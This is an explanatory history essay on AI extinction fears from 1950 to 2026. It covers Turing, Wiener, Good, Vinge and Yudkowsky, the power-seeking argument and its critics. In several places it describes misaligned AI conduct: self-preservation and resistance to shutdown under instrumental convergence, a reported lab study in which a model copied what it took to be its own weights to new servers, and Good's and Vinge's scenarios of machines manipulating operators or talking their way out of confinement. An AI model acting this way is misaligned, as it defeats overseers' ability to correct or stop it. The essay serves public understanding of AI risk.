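# How AI Scientists Came to Fear Human Extinction from AI, 1950 to 2026

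## What do people fear from advanced AI?

Since 1950, some of the scientists who built artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that machines more capable than people could escape human control, and that humanity might not survive. Others in the field have called the idea baseless, or a distraction from the harm that AI already does. For most of that time, few AI researchers wanted to discuss it. Then, over about fifteen years, the worry spread from the margins of the field to some of its leaders, and then to the general public.

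In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the prominent researchers Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. The panel's chairs reported "overall skepticism" about runaway machine intelligence and large-scale loss of control (Horvitz and Selman, 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*). One subgroup wanted scientists to explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told TIME in 2023 that he used to raise the subject to see how people reacted, since many found it "completely bonkers".

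In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the method behind nearly all current AI, signed a one-sentence statement with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). By September 2026, 73% of Americans polled were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (2026), the share of American liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%.

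### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means, loosely, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. A single program that could do a company's taxes, analyse its laboratory results and translate its contracts would be a candidate. People disagree about the exact definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, extends it to "all or almost all cognitive tasks". OpenAI's founding charter instead refers to "most" economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this wording leaves open which tasks count and how many of them make up "most".

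*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to measure AGI. It took a well-educated adult as the standard and borrowed tests that psychologists use on people, covering ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Surveys of researchers often use another milestone, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) used the term for machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The research group AI Impacts used a much stricter standard in its later surveys, which defined HLMI as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

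When one person says AGI has arrived and another says it is decades away, they may agree about what the machines can do and disagree only about what "AGI" means. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some commercial models already amount to a kind of AGI, while some commentators deny that anyone will ever build it.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Such a machine would outdo Nobel laureates at physics and career diplomats at negotiation, not just predict the shapes of proteins better than any biologist. Many people who expect superintelligence expect it to come through an *intelligence explosion*, rapid growth in ability once AI systems do the work of improving AI. For instance, if a model wrote better AI software than its makers do, it could write its own successor, which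 could do the same again, faster. The mathematician I. J. Good published this argument in the 1960s. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) notes that Good thought the first superintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A shopping assistant that finds its user the cheapest suitable flight is aligned with the user in that respect. If it instead steers the user to whichever airline pays commission, it is not aligned with the user, though it is aligned with its designers if they intended this. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. For example, a program might copy itself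 to rented servers in a dozen countries and keep working after its maker switches off the original.

An *existential risk*, the most serious kind, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people lived under it.

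### The core argument

The argument that connects these terms does not require AI to be conscious or malicious. In this argument, a system has a goal if it reliably steers events towards some outcome, whether or not it feels anything.

1. Companies will build AI systems that plan and act on their own and are better than people at the skills that bring power, such as science, persuasion and strategy.
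2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from what people intended.
3. Most goals reward gaining power and keeping it, so such systems will resist correction.
4. A system much more capable than people could prevail over them, and humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument in much the same way. The best-known longer version is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which uses six premises and a deadline of 2070. Carlsmith split the opening step into two claims: that such systems will become feasible and affordable, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. He also added a separate premise that the loss of human power would be a catastrophe.

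Small experiments provide some evidence for the claim about stray goals. Engineers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they reward something measurable instead. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an experiment in which researchers wanted a system to stack a red toy brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick. The system learned to turn the red brick on its end. This is called goal misspecification, because the reward did not match what the researchers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the system still learns the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to fetch a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither system put anyone in danger, and much of the dispute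 is about how far such errors would grow in a powerful system.

The claim about power rests on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals would have the same sub-goals. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that looks for a cure for cancer would both do better if they had more computers and nobody could turn them off. According to Burden and colleagues, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed a list of such "drives", including self-preservation and resistance to any change of goals, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea under its present name.

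A reliable off switch is hard to design for an AI system that always chooses the highest-scoring action. Burden and colleagues describe work by Nate Soares and others that found problems with every way of scoring shutdown. If shutdown scores too low, the system has reason to prevent it. If shutdown scores too high, the system has reason to provoke its overseers into pressing the button. If the designers balance the scores so that the system is indifferent, it has reason to take wild risks, because being shut down after a bad result would not lower its score. The result concerns idealised agents, and it is an open question how closely real AI systems resemble them.

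The last step would require a system to hide its conduct from overseers, carry out long plans and block attempts to regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, found early signs of these abilities, though far short of what a system would need. In one laboratory study, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), and the model copied them to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

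A person's estimate of the probability of the whole disaster is called their *p(doom)*. Carlsmith calculated his by giving each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplying the results. In 2021 he got about 5%. Multiplying lowers the total quickly, so even six premises at 60% each come to less than 5%. Two people who differ modestly at every step can also end up with very different totals. Published estimates don't all measure the same thing, either. Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070, whereas Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a better than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within ten years.

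### Where the critics get off

Some critics reject the first step. They doubt that anyone will build machines that are powerful enough or, like most of the AAAI panel in 2009, that AI would improve itself in an intelligence explosion.

Another camp accepts that AI could become powerful but doubts that its goals would go badly wrong. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have stressed that language models understand a good deal about morality and so don't need such exact instructions. Thorstad, who takes the same view, told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused because the point was to save lives. A model's answer to a hypothetical question may not predict how a more capable agent would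 act.

The claim about power also has critics. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, holds that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless somebody builds one in. Thorstad argues that agents will not necessarily pursue power just because it would help with many goals, let alone pursue it as far as permanently disempowering humanity, which the argument requires. He observes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

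Some experts accept that AI systems may misbehave but argue that people monitoring them will notice dangerous behaviour in time to stop it. A few philosophers question whether the end of human rule would be a catastrophe, since our successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

### Three worries that share a name

People use "AI risk" for at least three worries. The argument above concerns loss of control, in which a system acts in ways nobody wanted. In misuse, the system follows instructions, and the danger comes from the person giving them. A perfectly obedient system would remove the worry about loss of control but would, if anything, make misuse easier. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

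People also worry about harms that are already here or close at hand, such as bias, lost jobs and fading skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which doctors who had worked with AI for some months became about 6% worse at spotting tumours without it. The report also finds that demand for early-career workers is falling in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing, but it finds no effect on overall employment.

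These fears overlap. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms by who is accountable for them, and one of its categories covers harms with no culprit. In one scenario, companies automate one job after another because their competitors do, and then trade mostly with other automated companies. Eventually they form a self-sufficient web of production that uses up farmland and drinking water, and nobody can stop it. What began with job losses ends with humanity in danger, without any machine rebelling or anyone ordering the harm.

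AI could lead to human extinction in more than one way. A terrorist could cause it with an AI-designed virus even if humans perfectly controlled every AI system, so a signature on the 2023 statement doesn't show which danger the signer had in mind. People who tell pollsters they fear AI may also have different dangers in mind. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

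### The field in outline

Confidence in AI has risen and collapsed more than once since the 1950s.

- **1956.** A summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire launches AI as a field. Its organisers conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Grand promises follow. Herbert Simon, one of the participants, predicts that a computer will be world chess champion within ten years, a forecast that Open Philanthropy (2016) recounts; it takes forty.
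- **Mid-1970s.** The first *AI winter* sets in. The term means a period in which funding and confidence shrink after expectations fail.
- **Around 1990.** A second winter follows, as companies lose faith in expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules. General human-level AI becomes a distant guiding idea, and most researchers turn to narrower problems.
- **2012.** *Deep learning* breaks through. The method trains neural networks, many layers of simple computing units, on large amounts of data. The basic idea is decades old, but faster hardware now lets researchers use it at scale, and within a few years such networks recognise images well and beat a world champion at the board game Go.
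- **2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a *large language model*, a neural network that learns to predict text.
- **2026.** AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, do much of the coding at the companies that make them. Daniela Amodei puts the coding ability of Claude, Anthropic's model, on a level with that of the company's top engineers, according to *Pathways to AGI*.

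## What did the founders of AI hope for and fear, 1950 to 1976?

Writers of satire and fiction described the danger before scientists did. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He argued that because people were improving machines daily and giving them more power to regulate themselves, humans would eventually become the inferior race. He proposed destroying every machine immediately, as lukeprog (2012) recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the danger. Butler was a satirist, and it is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. In 1920 the Czech playwright Karel Čapek published *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot". Its artificial workers rebel and kill every human except one man. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two of the first scientists to warn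 about thinking machines, both mentioned Butler.

### Turing on machines taking control

Turing was a British mathematician who worked out the basic theory of computers and helped break German codes in the Second World War. His *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers would do well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

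Much of the paper answers objections. Some people thought that only God could give a soul. Turing replied that building a thinking machine would usurp God's power no more than having children does. Others pointed to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system leaves some truths unprovable. Turing answered that nobody had shown human minds to be free of such limits. Another objection was that a machine might write a sonnet but feel nothing. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that other people think either.

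The objection that mattered most for the later debate about danger came from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer. She held that it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He also suggested that programmers might write something like a child's mind and then teach it, instead of writing an adult mind.

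Turing gave the name "heads in the sand" to the objection that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope they are impossible. He thought it too weak to need refuting and suggested that people who felt that way needed consolation. He was right that dreading something is not evidence that it is impossible, but he did not ask whether the dread was reasonable. Burden and colleagues note that he also admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own views.

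A year later, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) argued that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he concluded, we should "have to expect the machines to take control".

Turing (1951) was milder in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC broadcast of 15 May. He said that if a machine could think, it might think better than we do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. Wilks (2019) quotes the passage in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*

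In these talks, Turing reached the conclusion of the modern argument but gave very little of the reasoning for it. He went straight from machines being cleverer than us to their being in control of us, without explaining why a machine would try to take control. He said nothing about human extinction, and in the broadcast he seems to have worried more about human pride than human survival.

### Wiener, Samuel and the monkey's paw

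Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) explained how a machine could do great harm without any wish to rule. He started from an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). Learning programs of this kind score each possible move by factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. Between games, they adjust the weight of each factor to fit the record of wins and losses. Wiener reported that such a machine could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

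His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A machine that learns will act in ways its designers did not foresee.
2. It may act faster than people can work out what it is doing.
3. People can stop a harmful action only if they find out about it in time, however good the off switch.
4. So if the machine's purpose differs from what people want, they may discover the difference only after the damage is done.

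Wiener therefore argued that people must be sure in advance that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He compared the machine's overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he does not sense the position of his body.

To show how a purpose can go wrong, he retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A man gets a talisman that grants three wishes and asks for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works comes to tell him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering the family £200 as consolation. The father wishes for his son back, and a ghost knocks at the door. He uses his last wish to send it away. The talisman gave the father exactly what he asked for, but he had not specified anything else he cared about.

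Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. Programmers could not train a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. They would have to use war games instead. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the nation.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal, *Science*, that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer has specified.

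Samuel was right that machines had no will, but no step in Wiener's argument depends on one. Samuel also repeated Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what it is programmed to do. That is true in the sense that a programmer writes the rules, but it gives little comfort, because the programmer may not know what the rules will lead to, as was the case with Samuel's own checkers program. Wiener located the danger in what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions". In Wiener's example, the talisman was asked for money, and the son's death was a step toward providing it.

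The statistician I. J. Good gave a similar reply to the saying that computers do only what people program them to do. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the saying had "begun to wear thin", because programs were already finding some proofs better than those their programmers would have thought of. One program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. Samuel's reply is also less convincing today because modern neural networks learn most of their behaviour from data, without anyone specifying the rules in advance.

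Wiener's argument also has gaps. A machine's speed is dangerous only where people let it take fast, irreversible actions, and they can often slow it down, limit what it may do or test it first. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. But six months is long enough for an owner to notice the surplus, so the failure would come from his inattention rather than the machine's speed.

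Wiener also gave little reason to think that a machine would resist correction once people noticed the error. He came closest when he compared machines to slaves, writing that masters want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Slaves have interests of their own, however, and whether a machine would have any is the point in dispute. The strength of Wiener's case is that it applies even to machines less intelligent than people, if people give them enough power.

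Samuel never came to share Wiener's fears. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) accused him of an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and judged his fears "largely unjustified". Twenty years of useful computers supported Samuel's view, though those computers were weak by later standards. Samuel also pointed out that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he believed computers would always be far cruder than brains, and that microchips had since narrowed the gap. That seems to support Wiener's later worry.

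### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Turing on the German codes, and the two men had talked about intelligent machines during the war. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with a hope: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." The paper's most famous paragraph can be set out as an argument, with one premise that Good did not state:

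1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same, and the gains would keep coming, large and fast. (This is the unstated premise.)
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

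Good is a little hasty even in concluding that the machine could design one better than itself. He defines it as surpassing any single person, but a large community of engineers would have built it. To improve on their work, it would have to surpass all of them together, or at least add something to what they could do.

The weakest part of the argument is its unstated premise that the gains from each redesign do not shrink too fast. If the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested in 1949 that there might be a threshold for explosive growth. According to lukeprog, he thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex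 ones in an explosive process. But he did not say how anyone would know whether a given machine was above that level.

Bottlenecks could slow the machines' progress even if returns did not diminish. If each new generation took a year, half for design and half for building and testing, a machine that could design its successor instantly would still need six months to build and test it. To go faster, it would also have to speed up the factories and the experiments.

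Good considered some of these difficulties in his 1962 essay. He discussed a possible "ceiling" to machine intelligence, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. He also wondered whether a brain could have too many neurons to organise, just as a business or country can be too large. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good AI would take a long time over them.

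Good offered little evidence that superhuman machines would come soon after human-level ones. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price, but he did not explain how he got that figure. Still, the objections are mostly about how fast and how far machines would improve. Machines could become more capable than people even if their improvement stopped well short of an explosion.

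I. J. Good's condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it, would make people rely on the machine's own advice. They would have little reason to trust that advice unless the machine were already docile.

By 1959 he had already written a first version of the argument, which lukeprog quotes. It said that the outcome might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. In 1965 he joked that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain".

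In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) no longer thought that an off switch would be enough. He suggested that the machine could recommend well-paid older men who did not fear for their jobs as its operators, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned. Good therefore thought people had to watch its "motivation", as they should with politicians. He went well beyond Turing and Wiener by describing a machine that works to keep itself running. He also proposed an association to deal with the dangers, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

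Good's last known view was darker. In 1998 he wrote a short third-person autobiography to accompany an award, saying that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote that "he thinks we are lemmings". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports that nobody read the text aloud at the ceremony and that Good's longtime assistant gave him a copy after Good's death. The words seem authentic, but they are a few playful lines and not a worked-out case. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, adds that Good expected machines to rewrite their own programming, which is not in the passage Barrat printed.

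The reason Good did give was the opposite of one of his earlier hopes. In 1962 he had imagined that an American and a Soviet machine would meet at a summit, decide to join together, and perhaps lead the way to world government.

### What the optimists predicted

Many of the people who were actually writing AI programs were more excited than afraid. In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, told an audience of operations researchers that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". He and his colleague Allen Newell published the talk the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years comes from this talk, with the proviso "unless the rules bar it from competition". The talk made three other forecasts for the same period:

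- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), Simon predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". This was a far bolder claim than the chess forecast, since it covered plumbing and surgery as well as thought.

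Marvin Minsky, who helped found MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in *Computation* (1967) that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A more famous prediction appeared in November 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky insisted that the magazine had misquoted him. The same article quotes him as saying of future computers that, if we're lucky, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Both quotations are weaker evidence of what he believed than the 1967 book, which he wrote himself.

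John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop with Minsky and two others. They predicted "a significant advance" on one or more problems if "a carefully selected group of scientists work on it together for a summer". People often exaggerate this into a plan to solve AI in one summer. McCarthy made a more specific prediction in 1968, when he bet the chess master David Levy that a computer would beat Levy within ten years. McCarthy lost the bet in 1978.

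Those who worried about AI were hardly more cautious about dates than the optimists. Good guessed in 1962 that his intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century. Wiener, an exception, declined to make a forecast of his own, though his friends expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years. The hopeful and the fearful mostly agreed about how fast machines would improve, but it was the fearful who asked what would happen next.

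### Weizenbaum's moral objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected to AI for reasons that did not depend on any forecast. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's statements back into questions. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it might ask how long they had been unhappy. The program understood nothing, yet people confided in it. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists began to talk about automated treatment, which appalled Weizenbaum.

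In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) mocked the typical essay about computers, which lists all the good they have done and then cautions about certain problems. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he asked instead which tasks people should never hand over to computers. He argued that computers can calculate, but a judge or a therapist needs judgement, which comes from having lived a human life. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

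Weizenbaum thought a computer should not act as a therapist even if it was perfectly obedient, and he blamed the people who gave it that role. He reported that McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum thought this missed the point, because even a computer that knew everything a judge knows should not pass sentence. His argument did not involve extinction or loss of control.

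The difficulty is deciding which tasks to put off limits and how much to give up by doing so. If a program gave fairer sentences than a tired or prejudiced judge, many defendants would presumably prefer the program, and Weizenbaum would have to explain why they should not have it. McCarthy reviewed the book in the year it came out and called it "moralistic and incoherent".

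## Why did the worry stay outside mainstream AI until about 2010?

By the early 1970s, the optimists' predictions were reaching their deadlines, and funders of AI research had begun to check them. Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who studied fluids and had never worked in AI, to assess the field. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, including Good, Minsky and McCarthy. The council published his survey, with replies from other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

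### How grand predictions became an embarrassment

Lighthill found respectable work at the two ends of the field, with some successes in programs that automated one particular job and in computer models of parts of the brain. Researchers had hoped to connect the two by building robots with more general abilities, but he thought this work had gone badly enough to raise doubts about whether AI was a single subject.

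Lighthill put much of the blame on the *combinatorial explosion*. A program that looks for a solution by trying possibilities soon has too many to try. In a typical chess position a player has about 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means checking 810,000 positions (30 × 30 × 30 × 30). Looking five moves ahead for each side means checking about 590 trillion. A computer a thousand times faster could search only one move further for each side. He argued that the successful programs worked because people had filled them with detailed knowledge of one subject, such as how a molecule's structure affects its readings in a mass spectrometer, so their success gave little hope for a general method.

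Some "able and respected scientists" had written to Lighthill that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He replied that it would be wise to compare past predictions with performance. He also suggested, while calling the theory highly uncertain, that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth.

McCarthy pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers. Some of Lighthill's verdicts no longer hold. He thought machine reading of handwriting was "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s neural networks were reading handwritten cheques for American banks. Still, his assessment of the machines of 1972 was mostly fair. After his report, Britain's academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

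The recovery came from the kind of program Lighthill had praised. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, each with hundreds or thousands of rules about one trade. One of the best known, XCON, worked out which parts were needed for each computer ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation. But people had to get the rules from experts and keep revising them, and the programs could go absurdly wrong on cases the rules did not cover. In the late 1980s the market for the specialised computers that ran much of this software collapsed, and investors left.

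Researchers who had lived through both winters learned to promise less. Speech recognition groups competed to lower their error rates on shared sets of recordings, and others did the same with images of handwritten digits, which gave funders results they could check. Some researchers avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and said they worked on machine learning or informatics. Talk of human-level AI sounded like the earlier promises that had damaged the field.

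This helps explain why so few of them discussed the dangers of superhuman machines, since they would first have had to say that such machines were coming. But it can't be the whole explanation, because hardly anyone in the field worried in the 1960s either, when a researcher could predict human-level AI within twenty years without much risk to his career.

### Who went on thinking about superhuman machines

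Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, believed that intelligent machines threatened our existence and that we should build them anyway. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, quoted by lukeprog, he argued that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve or an asteroid will hit the Earth. A bigger and more competent culture is more likely to foresee such dangers and deal with them, and if it grows fast enough it has some chance of surviving forever. So we have "very little choice", he wrote, "if our culture is to remain viable".

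The argument works only if a civilisation of machines still counts as ours, which Moravec thought it would. It is also an odd reason to rush. The asteroid that finished off the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago, so humanity could presumably afford a few centuries to make the machines safe. (Viruses are a better reason for haste.)

Minsky was enthusiastic too, though he had also seen the danger. In his 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*, he warned against programs that make themselves more and more powerful. He thought it would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for them to put their goals ahead of ours, and he cited "The Monkey's Paw", as Wiener had. Ten years later, in a *Scientific American* article called "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", Minsky answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." The comparison is reassuring because children usually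 take after their parents, but Minsky's afterword had explained why machines might not.

Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, was more frightened. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. "Shortly after, the human era will be ended," he wrote. He popularised the word *singularity* for this moment, after which he thought the world would be beyond human understanding. According to Burden and colleagues, he considered the physical extinction of the human race one possible result.

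Vinge also didn't think that people could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their houses by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. The prisoner could plan for a year in about half a minute of the masters' time, and would eventually come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. People could refuse to take any advice from a superhuman machine, but then there would be little point in building it.

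Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, expected much the same event and looked forward to it. He dated the singularity to 2045 and predicted 20,000 years' worth of progress in the 21st century. But he acknowledged the danger. In his late-1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he answers "Yeah, basically" when an imaginary reader asks whether we are risking the survival of the human race for these benefits.

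A conversation with Kurzweil alarmed Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In his 2000 *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Joy argued that intelligent robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines posed a danger that nuclear bombs don't, because they could copy themselves. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. Kurzweil objected that a broad ban would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground, where nobody could watch it. This objection is a serious problem for Joy's proposal, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about the danger.

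These writers mostly agreed that superhuman machines were coming, and several of them thought humans might not survive the change. They disagreed about whether this would be a loss. Someone who sees the machines as humanity's heirs can accept Vinge's forecast and be cheerful about it.

Outsiders tended to find the discussion strange, whichever side they heard. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation only even odds of surviving the 21st century. Yet Burden and colleagues note that in *Our Final Century* he put Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to rise to heaven.

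### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known person warning about AI, began as an enthusiast. He was born in 1979, had no university education, and decided on his life's work when he read a passage by Vinge about intelligences greater than our own. By 17 he was writing essays in favour of reaching the singularity.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructs an argument he had made in 1997. He had reasoned that life either has a meaning or doesn't. If it doesn't, nothing we do matters, so we can ignore that possibility when deciding what to do. If it does, people have failed to find it in 2,500 years of philosophy, so we need a superintelligence to find it for us. And if the superintelligence wiped us out, it must be because that was the right thing to do.

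Yudkowsky's argument fails at its last step, where he assumed that any mind clever enough to work out what was right would do it. A machine might understand human morality and still not act on it, just as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it. He was also in a hurry, because he feared that somebody would build weapons out of molecular machines before anyone built a superintelligence.

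In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. The organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". In its early years it started developing a programming language, Flare, to help create a superhuman AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI now regards human extinction as the default outcome if companies succeed in building smarter-than-human AI.

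The reversal was gradual. Yudkowsky and Ruby, in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, date it to roughly 2000 to 2003. At first Yudkowsky kept the plan and added a safeguard. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he set out to describe a mind whose design would make it benevolent. Burden and colleagues report that he already expected the first self-improving AI to have "nearly absolute physical power", but he seems to have thought that people could control it if they made it friendly. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he mocked his younger self for fighting a rearguard action, finding new justifications for the same old plan and never admitting that he had been wrong.

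He finally changed his mind when he stopped thinking that intelligence brings wisdom with it and began to see it as the ability to steer the future towards particular outcomes, whether good or bad. He also came to accept emotionally that the project could fail and kill everyone, which he had previously admitted only in theory.

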